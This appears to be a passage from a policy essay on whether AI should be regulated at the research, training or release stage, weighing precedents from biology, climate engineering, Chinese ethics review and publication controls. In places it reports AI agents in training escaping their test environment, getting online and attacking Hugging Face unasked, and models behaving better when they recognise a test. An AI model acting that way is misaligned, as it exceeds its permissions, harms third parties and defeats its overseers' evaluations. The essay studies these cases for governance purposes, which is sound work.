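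A faster estimate comes from the governance team at MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, counting post-training as well, compared with about 3 in the older data. A thousandfold saving takes more than six years at the old rate, and between 20 months and two and a half years at MIRI's. But these figures describe catching up with a model that somebody has already built with a large training run, when everyone else knows that it can be done. They are a good reason to worry about how quickly a dangerous ability will spread, and a much weaker one to expect the ability to appear first in a small lab.

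None of this refutes Byrnes, because he is talking about a different kind of algorithm. He uses the same comparison between LSTMs and transformers to argue that if those two designs have different curves, a brain-like design could have another. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long history of gains in language models comes from their reliance on data and computation, which a brain-like system would not share. Gundlach and colleagues also find that progress came mostly from one rare change of design, which fits his picture better than a steady accumulation of small improvements would. But their study does remove the easiest argument for his scenario, which is that ordinary progress is heading there anyway. That leaves the argument from the brain, which measurements of language models cannot settle.

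### How well small experiments predict large models

A reviewer of early research would have to predict what a large model will be like before it exists. Developers have the same problem, because they want to know this before they pay to train the model. They have put a lot of effort into scaling laws, which are curves fitted to results from small models that predict how loss will fall as models grow.

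*Small-Scale Experiments* finds that such laws hold even for models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. But small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training starts. The researchers saw no reliable pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. The pattern became visible at 64 combinations and accurate only at 256. A team that tried too few could honestly report that little changes as its model grows, so anyone reviewing small experiments would need to ask how many combinations the team had tried.

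Even the accurate laws don't extrapolate very far. Curves that the researchers fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters still worked at 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest fitted model. When they repeated the exercise with fresh samples and extended the curves further, the predictions diverged from one another. They also returned to the question about normalisation layers, and this time small experiments pointed to the right answer, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But reaching that answer took judgement, because one reasonable way of extending the curves predicted that the losing design would eventually come out ahead.

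All of that concerns loss, but people worry about what a model can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier findings that two models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they learned from the same data. A developer can use this to choose the better of two designs, but not to predict what abilities the model will have.

Studies disagree about how well performance on particular tasks can be predicted. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts test scores directly from the pre-training budget, without using the loss, and this worked on several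 popular benchmarks. The paper also gives a formula for how often a model will solve a coding problem if it gets many attempts, which is relevant to hacking because one success is often enough.

These results can both be right, since performance may be more predictable on popular benchmarks than on most tasks. But both concern pre-training and skill, and a score on a coding benchmark is weak evidence of whether a trained agent will break into other people's systems unasked.

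### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) puts research first, to the point that the whole company is effectively a research division. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. According to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), SSI began with one goal, one product and one roadmap, and went two years without publishing any research. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025 even though it had no revenue.

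The research direction of Sutskever's lab would interest Byrnes. Sutskever says the lab concentrates on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. He has also argued that AI has moved from an age of scaling, when more data and chips were enough, back to an age of research.

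SSI, however, is planning to use much more computing power. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chipmaker bought a stake in SSI in July 2026, and that SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Sutskever's explanation was that he has research worth scaling up. This is consistent with what Gundlach and colleagues would predict, and hard to reconcile with superintelligence on a gaming card. But SSI is only one company, and Nvidia has an interest in backing approaches that need a lot of chips.

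SSI's plans for a product are less clear. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) described it in July as promising no launch in the short term. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that one of its investors, Gavin Baker, expected a first model within days, and that some other investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. August seems to have passed without a public launch. According to rumours that nobody outside a small circle can confirm, the model can change its own parameters as it reads, so it keeps learning after training ends. If so, a test before release would describe the model only as it was on the day of the test, which is the problem Byrnes anticipated.

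A law that applied only from release would therefore have had nothing to examine at SSI for two years. A law that applied from large training runs would cover the company once it trained a large enough model, and the deal with Nvidia makes that more likely. Nvidia saw SSI's work earlier than either law would have allowed a regulator to. Exame reports that it agreed to invest only after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's secret research. So an outsider with enough to offer could assess unpublished research, although Nvidia was judging whether it was worth several billion dollars, and a regulator would have had to judge whether it was dangerous.

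## What is gained and lost by intervening earlier?

A regulator with Nvidia's access to SSI could have asked for almost any change to the research, but would have had little idea what to ask for. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." While a technology is new, people don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they do, change has become slow and expensive.

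### The Collingridge dilemma

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The harm is now well known, but changing cars is hard. Collingridge blamed the difficulty on entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too.

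Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to predict better. He advised choosing decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for in a technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle, among other cases. A frontier training run also has most of them.

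But once the run is over, the company can easily withdraw the model, at least while no one else has a copy. OpenAI ended almost all use of its research prototype within days of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Withdrawing a model is harder once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Collingridge advises making technologies easy to correct, but Croy objects that this costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge therefore needs the predictions he has given up on. Croy's solution is to treat prediction as a matter of degree. People in 1990 could not foresee everything that would follow from adopting the electric car, but they could forecast its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the car's. There is often a period before a technology becomes entrenched when people know something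 about its effects and can still act on it.

For a single AI model, that period probably begins during post-training and lasts until release. Alder's testers knew by then that the model could exploit security flaws, and no customer relied on it yet. The dilemma is worse for AI as a whole, because data centres, investments and habits build up whether or not any particular model is safe.

"Early" can therefore mean early in the history of AI or early in the development of one model. A law passed ten years from now could still apply from the first experiment on every new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is mainly concerned with timing in the history of AI when it describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

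### The case for acting early

Some harms leave no time to respond. Curl and Rozenshtein give the examples of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and a fake video that spreads in the last days of an election. They also point out that developers initially bear the cost of prevention and usually pass it on to customers. If the law applies only after harm occurs, the victims bear the cost and must seek compensation in courts that may be slow and expensive. People who can't afford a lawyer, or whose individual losses are too small to sue over, may get nothing.

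Another reason to intervene earlier is that a company will accept limits more easily before it has paid for a training run. Once it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars, it will want to use the result, and competition makes it harder to hold back. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites Uber's self-driving car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles.

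The cases from 2026 show that dangers can also appear before release. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, goes further than most who make this point. It wants governments to act before development as well as before deployment, because it considers tests of finished models necessary but not sufficient. A sufficiently capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, and the International AI Safety Report finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Other people can also remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, for as little as $200. Even if a company decides that a new model is too dangerous to release, someone can still steal it or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

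The Centre proposes that governments decide which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before anyone starts building the rest.

The Centre itself argues that dangerous abilities may become apparent only when a model is in real use, which weakens the case for this remedy. It notes that people got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing. If testers with a finished model miss such problems, a reviewer with only a proposal will miss more. A guarantee given before training would also have to cover abilities that developers can't yet predict reliably.

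The argument from theft still holds despite this reply, since nobody can steal a model that hasn't been built. The case for banning a whole type of system might hold too. The Centre mentions a proposal for regulating agents that plan over long periods, which a regulator could apply without predicting what any particular agent would do. But such agents are hard to define. A definition broad enough to include OpenAI's prototype, which the company had trained to be persistent, would probably include many ordinary coding agents.

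### Regulating use instead of development

The AI Now Institute's *Regulate AI Throughout the Entire Life Cycle of Development* calls on American states to regulate AI at every stage, with independent testing from data collection through deployment. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) opposes regulating development in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He argues that governments have usually regulated how people use a technology rather than how it is built. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker but doesn't regulate how hammers are made. Lawmakers likewise left the technical protocols behind websites and email unregulated and held people responsible for how they used them.

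Perault adds that rules on development don't directly protect anyone. Fraud is already illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and complicated duties for whoever trained the model won't change that. He would rather focus on training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. He also expects development rules to favour large companies, because they can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and start-ups can't.

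Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A law can partly address the point about start-ups by exempting companies below a certain size.

The comparison to a hammer is the weak part of Perault's argument. A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Perault was writing in January 2025, before any of the 2026 cases, and all his examples involve a person misusing a tool. His best answer would be that a company testing its model is also using it, so the law can hold the company responsible for the damage. That seems fair, but accepting it means agreeing to regulate much of what happens before release, even if only after something goes wrong.

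The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* offers support for Perault's side from a source without an investor's interest. It notes that testers of complex models struggle to anticipate all the conditions of real use, and cites a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but less so in real use. In fields such as criminal justice and insurance, where predictions have serious consequences, most organisations still use decades-old statistical methods, and safety is a major reason. If dangerous uses spread that slowly, regulators have time to watch them and respond. The company that built the model is an exception, because it can start using the model the day training ends.

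### Whether earlier rules are blunter

An overseer who acts early knows less about how people will use a system, so is likely to restrict harmless uses along with harmful ones. Curl and Rozenshtein, in their working paper for the Institute for Law and AI, state the general principle that interventions are blunter the further upstream they occur. A model that can write a fraudulent email can also write an honest advertisement, and detailed knowledge of viruses could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. Unlike a chip manufacturer, a company that sells an AI application can forbid one use and allow the rest.

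People who want to leave research alone sometimes borrow this principle, but "upstream" in the paper refers to the part of the supply chain made up of chip makers, cloud computing providers and data suppliers. Companies that develop models count as downstream, along with those that build applications. So the paper does not claim that checking a model in training is blunter than checking it at release. The reasoning still applies to some extent, because someone reviewing an idea also lacks context. It applies poorly to a half-trained agent that has just broken out of its test environment, because a reviewer can recognize that problem without knowing about future customers.

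The best reply to the principle comes from the same paper. Precise rules on use work only if the authorities can find the user and hold them responsible. When the user is anonymous, abroad or not a person, controlling something that everyone needs and few companies supply, such as advanced chips, can be more effective. Precise rules also burden whoever has to monitor each individual use.

The bluntness of early intervention matters most when it restricts research. Early review lets experts decide which ideas other people may pursue, and the experts can be wrong. Genus and Stirling give the example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Such mistakes are especially likely in a field with few experts, and many of the people qualified to review frontier AI research work for the companies that do it. Early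 review could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a Supreme Court ruling that creating and sharing information is speech, which makes rules on data open to challenge, and researchers might try the same argument. But freedom of research is not absolute, and committees in other fields already review experiments that put people at risk.

Early rules may also go out of date. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that fixed tests quickly become obsolete as models improve, and that developers may learn to pass them without making anything safer. A law written in early 2024 on the assumption that pre-training determines what a model can do would have needed revision by the end of the year, after OpenAI released o1. The usual remedy, letting an agency update the details, helps with tests and thresholds but helps less when the law applies to the wrong stage.

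### False alarms

A reviewer of early research also has the hard task of finding a few dangerous projects among many harmless ones. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. She reviews 10,000 research projects, 10 of them dangerous, and later 20 large training runs, 4 of them dangerous. The table shows the results she should expect on average.

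| Invented example | Research projects | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number reviewed | 10,000 | 20 |
| Dangerous | 10 | 4 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 8 | 3.2 |
| Harmless but flagged | About 500 | 0.8 |
| Dangerous but missed | 2 | 0.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.6% | 80% |

The reviewer is equally good at both tasks. She is 16 times as likely to flag a dangerous project as a harmless one (80% divided by 5%), so her flag multiplies the odds of danger by 16. This raises the odds from 10 to 9,990 to only 160 to 9,990 for a research project, and from 4 to 16 to 64 to 16, or four to one, for a training run. For half of her flags on research to be right, she would have to flag only about one harmless project in 1,250.

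American officials have faced this problem with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered whether to use them to screen staff at government laboratories for spies. Its example assumed 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test more accurate than the evidence supported. If the test caught 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. A stricter standard for failing someone could reduce the false alarms to 39, but then 8 of the 10 spies would pass. An appendix, National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, shows that the same test would produce 208 false alarms for each spy caught if one employee in 1,000 were a spy, but only about two if one in 10 were.

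The Council concluded that if agencies used the test at all, a failure should only trigger a closer investigation, but it noted that no more accurate test was available as a follow-up. AI developers do have such a test, because they can train the model and see what it does. A flag on a research project could therefore just require the company to test the first working version and report the results. Five hundred false alarms would then be a nuisance, but they would do far less damage to the field than cancelling 500 projects.

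### What the calculation leaves out

The reviewer's first list had 10 dangerous projects and her second had 4. What happened to the other six matters. If their teams gave up, flagging them early achieved nothing. If the projects did harm without a large training run, as Byrnes fears, the later check came too late or never happened. The share of correct flags is the same in both cases. It also leaves out harm during a run, such as OpenAI's agents getting online while still in training, which a check at the end could not have prevented.

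False alarms also cost different amounts at different stages. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a false alarm about a research project delays one researcher by two weeks. Five hundred of them would use up about 20 years of work, worth $10 million if a year costs $500,000. A false alarm about a training run might delay it by a month and cost $20 million, so the 0.8 false alarms the reviewer can expect would cost $16 million. On these assumptions, the project review's false alarms cost less in total, even though more than 98% of its flags are wrong, and it catches more than twice as many dangerous projects.

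These figures make early review look better than it would be. A reviewer who read one proposal a day would need about 40 working years to read 10,000. If a flag stops the work for good, the loss could be much greater than two weeks' pay, since one of the 500 wrongly flagged proposals might have led to an advance as important as the transformer. The example also assumes that she judges a proposal as well as she judges a trained model. If she catches only 30% of the dangerous proposals, she finds three and still raises about 500 false alarms.

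The results for training runs also depend on a guess about how many are dangerous, because nobody knows the true rate for either stage. If only one run in 20 were dangerous, 46% of her flags would be right instead of 80%.

### Delaying only the release

False alarms and delays also deprive the public of whatever good the system would have done. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher, thinks this loss is enormous. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. When he counts only the effects on people who already exist, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting in his models. Someone who also cares about future generations can reply that extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a delay might do them very little harm. In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course still includes a brief pause before full deployment,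 after the capability has been developed quickly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worries about a pause at that point. Its *Beware delaying public deployment*, a tentative post from about June 2026, assumes that companies will use their newest models to build the next ones. If a model with the wrong goals does that work, it can pass those goals to its successor. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be too capable to stop, or capable enough to appear safe in tests. So the decisive stage is earlier, when staff put the first model to work on research.

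Holding back the release does nothing about that stage and widens the gap between internal and public models. The public and most officials learn later what AI can do and have less time to respond. Fewer people can use the most powerful systems, and outside safety researchers have to study weaker ones. When the post appeared, Anthropic had been using a version of Claude Mythos internally since 24 February, and the public still had no access. The post concludes that nobody should delay release without also slowing development and internal use, and that it would be better for companies to release models that can automate AI research before using them for that research.

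The post acknowledges three objections. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, because criminals get the model later. Release also helps rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or train on its outputs. The author considers this perhaps the biggest drawback. A delay might also be a political step towards limits on internal use.

Making developers liable for harm could give them a reason to be careful well before release. The post raises the concern that liability would delay release without affecting internal deployment, on the grounds that internal deployment causes no direct harm. That already looks doubtful, because the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a month or so later were direct harm from unreleased models.

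The best reply to the main argument is that outsiders can learn about a model without being able to use it. A company could tell a regulator what its internal model can do and let evaluators test it, and criminals would gain nothing. The author thinks this limited access would miss most of the benefits of a public release, and it would certainly leave the most capable models in the same few hands. But it would deal with much of the ignorance that makes the gap dangerous, without releasing a model that can break into other people's computers.

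## Can research itself be overseen?

Funders, governments and cities have several times tried to oversee research long before anyone had a product to sell. The best-known attempts concerned biology, where a single experiment can be dangerous. The overseers usually had power over only some of the researchers doing the same work.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Some of them worried that they might create a new disease by accident. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they could discuss the risks. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met for that discussion in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as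 sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They put off the most dangerous experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Universities that broke them could lose their grants, but companies that took no NIH money could ignore them. Congress considered several bills to bind everyone and passed none, so NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily. Many did, but NIH could not punish those that didn't.

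NIH depended on researchers to report themselves, even when it funded their work. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material when it realised the mistake. The public found out months later from the journal *Science*.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap for private laboratories within its borders. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for riskier experiments, the city council suspended such work in July 1976 and appointed a board of residents, most without scientific training. After hearing months of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council put these rules into an ordinance that bound every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for it. Biotechnology companies still came to Cambridge, but they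 had strong reasons to be near Harvard and MIT. A town without such universities might have lost them, and any company that disliked the rules could still set up a few miles away.

Recombinant DNA research was easier to oversee than AI research for two reasons. NIH could relax its guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and began to within a few years. Collingridge would have approved of rules so easy to correct. It was also usually clear who had to follow the rules, because a biologist knew whether she was joining DNA from different species. No comparable step identifies the AI research that needs oversight. Alder's researcher, who plans to train a model on failed repairs, would be using the same techniques as thousands of people whose work is harmless.

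### Dangerous pathogens

The U.S. government still oversees research mostly through its funding. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers experiments that make a microbe or toxin more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The government can fund a project that only might have such a result after an independent panel has checked that it stays outside the banned category.

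The scientist makes the first judgement by stating in writing whether her project meets the definition. Her institution certifies the application, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If her work later takes a turn that may bring it under the ban, she has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. That rule would suit AI research rather well, because people would only have to recognise a danger when it appears, rather than foresee it from a proposal. OpenAI's staff had the opportunity to recognise one in May 2026, when agents in training got online.

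An institution that receives federal money for the life sciences must check all of its research in the field and report risky projects that others fund. Institutions that receive no such money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. In a footnote, the U.S. government concedes that stopping all such research would take a new law. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier policies did not cover research without federal funding either. The May 2025 executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* gave officials 180 days to develop and implement a strategy for this research. The new policy came more than eight months after that deadline and left further action on privately funded research for a working group to explore.

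Losing federal grants for up to five years would severely harm a university department, but it doesn't threaten a company that has never applied for one, and leading AI companies pay for their own research. The policy does warn institutions it doesn't cover that careless oversight may count against them when they seek federal contracts. An AI company that sells to the government might take that warning seriously.

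The policy mostly does not restrict computer work. A scientist may design a new biological agent on a computer, unless the project involves a country or institution that the government considers a concern. The restrictions apply once she proposes to make the agent. Biology therefore has a natural point for oversight, between designing an agent and making it. AI research has no such laboratory step, because the design and the finished system are both software. The closest equivalent is the computation that turns an idea into a trained model.

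It is too early to know what the policy will stop. It replaces a list of named agents with a general description of risk, which makes it harder to evade but also harder to apply. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists fear it will weaken preparation for outbreaks. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but a scientist may have to learn how a virus could evade a vaccine before she can improve the vaccine.

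### The SPICE balloon

A British climate engineering project shows how a gate inside a research programme can work. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The team did most of the work in laboratories and on computers, but also wanted to fly a balloon on a one-kilometre tether and pump a small amount of water up a hose to it, to learn how a much longer hose would behave. The water could not have affected the climate.

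The public research councils that funded SPICE made its test flight conditional on a review by an independent panel. In June 2011 the panel considered whether the trial was safe and legal, and whether the team had explained its purpose openly, thought through future uses of the technology, and found out what the public thought. The panel was satisfied about safety and the law but wanted more work on the rest. The councils postponed the flight that September, while campaign groups were objecting to it, and the team cancelled it in May 2012. The project's leader cited the lack of rules for such trials and a conflict of interest raised by a patent application from people connected with the project.

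The gate bound only one team, and only because the councils controlled its money. The modelling and laboratory studies went on as before, and the gate did not apply to anyone else who wanted to try climate engineering. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking any panel, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

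People can reasonably disagree about whether SPICE was a success. The panel delayed a harmless experiment because of what the technology might lead to, and a regulator with that power over AI could delay almost anything. But the delay allowed time for the patent problem to emerge, and a check limited to safety would not have. The councils could also tie their gate to a conspicuous event, a balloon flight with a set date and airfield. AI research rarely has such a conspicuous event before a large training run.

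### Ethics review in China

China requires companies to review some AI research before it starts, even when they pay for it themselves. Its general rules on ethics in science and technology, which Georgetown University's research centre CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), took effect in December 2023. They make each university, hospital or company responsible for reviewing its own work, and require outside experts to review projects on a high-risk list too.

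In April 2026 ten Chinese government bodies added rules specifically for AI. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the rules cover research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. This scope is broad enough to include basic research and does not depend on how much computation a project uses. But the project leader has to apply for review, so in practice she is usually the first to decide whether her work poses such a risk.

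If Alder were in Shanghai, its researcher would submit her plan to the company's ethics committee, describing the algorithm, data, expected uses, risks and emergency measures. At least five members would meet, drawn from fields that include AI, ethics and law. Within 30 days, or longer in a complicated case, they would approve the plan, ask for changes or refuse it. They would normally review the project at least once a year and could suspend it. A company without a suitable committee can send its projects to an outside service centre. If a project is on the high-risk list, local officials arrange a second review by experts, who also have 30 days. Follow-up reviews then take place at least every six months. State-owned companies under the central government apply to a ministry instead.

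The committee would ask Alder's researcher about bias in her data, privacy, record-keeping and whether users could control the system. When discussing control, someone might wonder about an agent that gets round its permissions. But nobody would have a model to test, and the criteria barely cover skills such as hacking.

The high-risk list also focuses on effects on people and society. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, mentions systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour or health. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*, the earlier draft named models that can influence public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at stake. A persistent coding agent like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack might not be on such a list, partly because the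 rules have a different purpose. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* summarises the draft's aim as protecting human life and the social order led by the Communist Party.

A company's own committee has an obvious conflict of interest, although the rules require companies to let it work independently. But its members, unlike government officials, can look at secret work without the company having to disclose anything.

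Little is known about enforcement. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other authorities are responsible for supervision. No Chinese company appears to have announced that its committee refused an important AI project. Committees may approve nearly everything, researchers may drop doubtful plans before applying, or companies may not disclose refusals. The strongest incentive to comply may come later, when companies file their algorithms with the state and, according to Geopolitechs, have to submit proof of ethics review. A company therefore has more reason to document its review of a product it plans to launch than of a model it intends to keep for its own staff.

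### Stanford's condition on grants

American universities already have committees that review research on human subjects. Federal rules tell these committees not to consider the long-range effects of applying what a study finds, so most AI research never comes before them. In 2020 Stanford University started an Ethics and Society Review for research that these committees miss. A Stanford institute that funds AI projects agreed to withhold grants until applicants completed the review.

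In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year. Applicants wrote a short statement about how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. Early applicants often named a danger and then argued it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking for specific changes to the design. A panel drawn from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reviewed the proposals that the institute wanted to fund, with at least two members reading each one. The panel could recommend against a grant, but the institute made the final decision.

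The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In a survey of the small projects, 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced their design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging but weak. The people who designed the review also evaluated it, although they brought in outsiders to do the interviews. Twelve of the 35 project leaders did not reply to the survey. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied to the programme because of the review. Some of the changes were also modest. One team wanted to build a sensor to measure stress at work, and the panel worried that employers would use it to spy on staff. After a meeting and further correspondence, the team promised to explain the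 importance of its privacy protections in every paper it published, and the panel accepted this.

The review did catch some dangers at the proposal stage. Stanford HAI (2024), in a letter to the US National Science Foundation, describes a team that planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. Reviewers have a fair chance of foreseeing misuse when a project has one clear application, but they have far less information to judge an improvement to general-purpose training.

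By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research funds. The panel had raised deliberate misuse as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects and bias in 80%. Those figures make sense for a panel that coaches researchers, as Stanford wanted, but they would be useless for choosing which projects to stop, because a warning that applies to most projects hardly distinguishes between them.

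This arrangement depends on control of funding. Checklists and voluntary advice attract people who already care, and Bernstein and colleagues call funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage in the university". They suggest that a company could attach a similar review to other resources, such as permission to hire. Access to chips would probably work better at an AI company, since a researcher can start a project without a new colleague but not without computation. But the company decides who gets its chips, so an outside body would have to persuade it, or a law would have to compel it, before such a review could delay any research.

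### Controls on publication

Conferences can also review research, although only after it is finished. Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, adopted ethics guidelines in 2021. That year it rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others conditionally, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). In 2023 another large conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. Authors can still post rejected papers online, and the threat of rejection doesn't deter a company that doesn't want to publish, as was the case with SSI for two years.

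A government could go further and forbid publication by law to keep a dangerous method from spreading. A breach would be easy to see because it would be public, but by then anyone could have copied the method.

Experience with reasoning models suggests that secrecy would often delay the spread of a discovery only briefly. DeepSeek published a method for building them four months after OpenAI released o1, and an American ban on publication would not have applied to a company in China. Nor would a ban stop a company from using its own discoveries. The public would be worse off in some respects, because independent safety researchers learn how models work largely from published papers. They would know less about the methods behind the most capable systems while companies continued to develop them.

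The United States already has powers to keep some research secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them as precedents for AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

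Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a patent application appears to threaten national security, an agency can order the inventor not to publish, disclose or even use the invention. The government has issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. Until 1996 it also treated many cryptographic techniques as munitions, which restricted their export. Officials were restricting a technology that was useful to criminals and spies but also turned out to be essential for public safety, since ordinary online payments now depend on strong cryptography.

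Born-secret rules worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because officials could describe the subject fairly precisely and few people outside government worked on it. An equivalent rule for AI would have to define dangerous knowledge in a field with tens of thousands of researchers. Companies can avoid secrecy orders by keeping their methods as trade secrets, as AI companies often do, because an agency finds out about an invention when someone applies for a patent. The orders also make independent oversight harder, because they prevent inventors from showing their work to outside experts.

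### MIRI's draft ban

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want governments to stop some research altogether. They fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10% chance of this would be unacceptable. They have drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards it for as long as safety research needs, possibly for decades. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. These are its main limits on development:

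| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Forbidden |
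| Research on better general training methods, on training outside monitored sites, or on better AI chips | Either monitored or forbidden, as a technical body decides |
| Research on one application, such as medical diagnosis, that does not advance general abilities | Free |

The ban on research would also cover funding, teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it here. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability by about a factor of three each year, according to the estimate they use. A single idea occasionally brings a much larger and more sudden reduction. And a different approach to AI, such as one modelled on the brain, might need very little computation.

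Some arithmetic illustrates the first reason. The threshold for forbidding a training run is 100 times the threshold for monitoring one. If the computation required falls threefold each year, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ operations will take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train such a model without asking permission. At the faster rates MIRI estimated for catching up with existing models, the same drop would take about 14 to 20 months. The countries in the agreement would have to either keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring hobbyists or stop the research.

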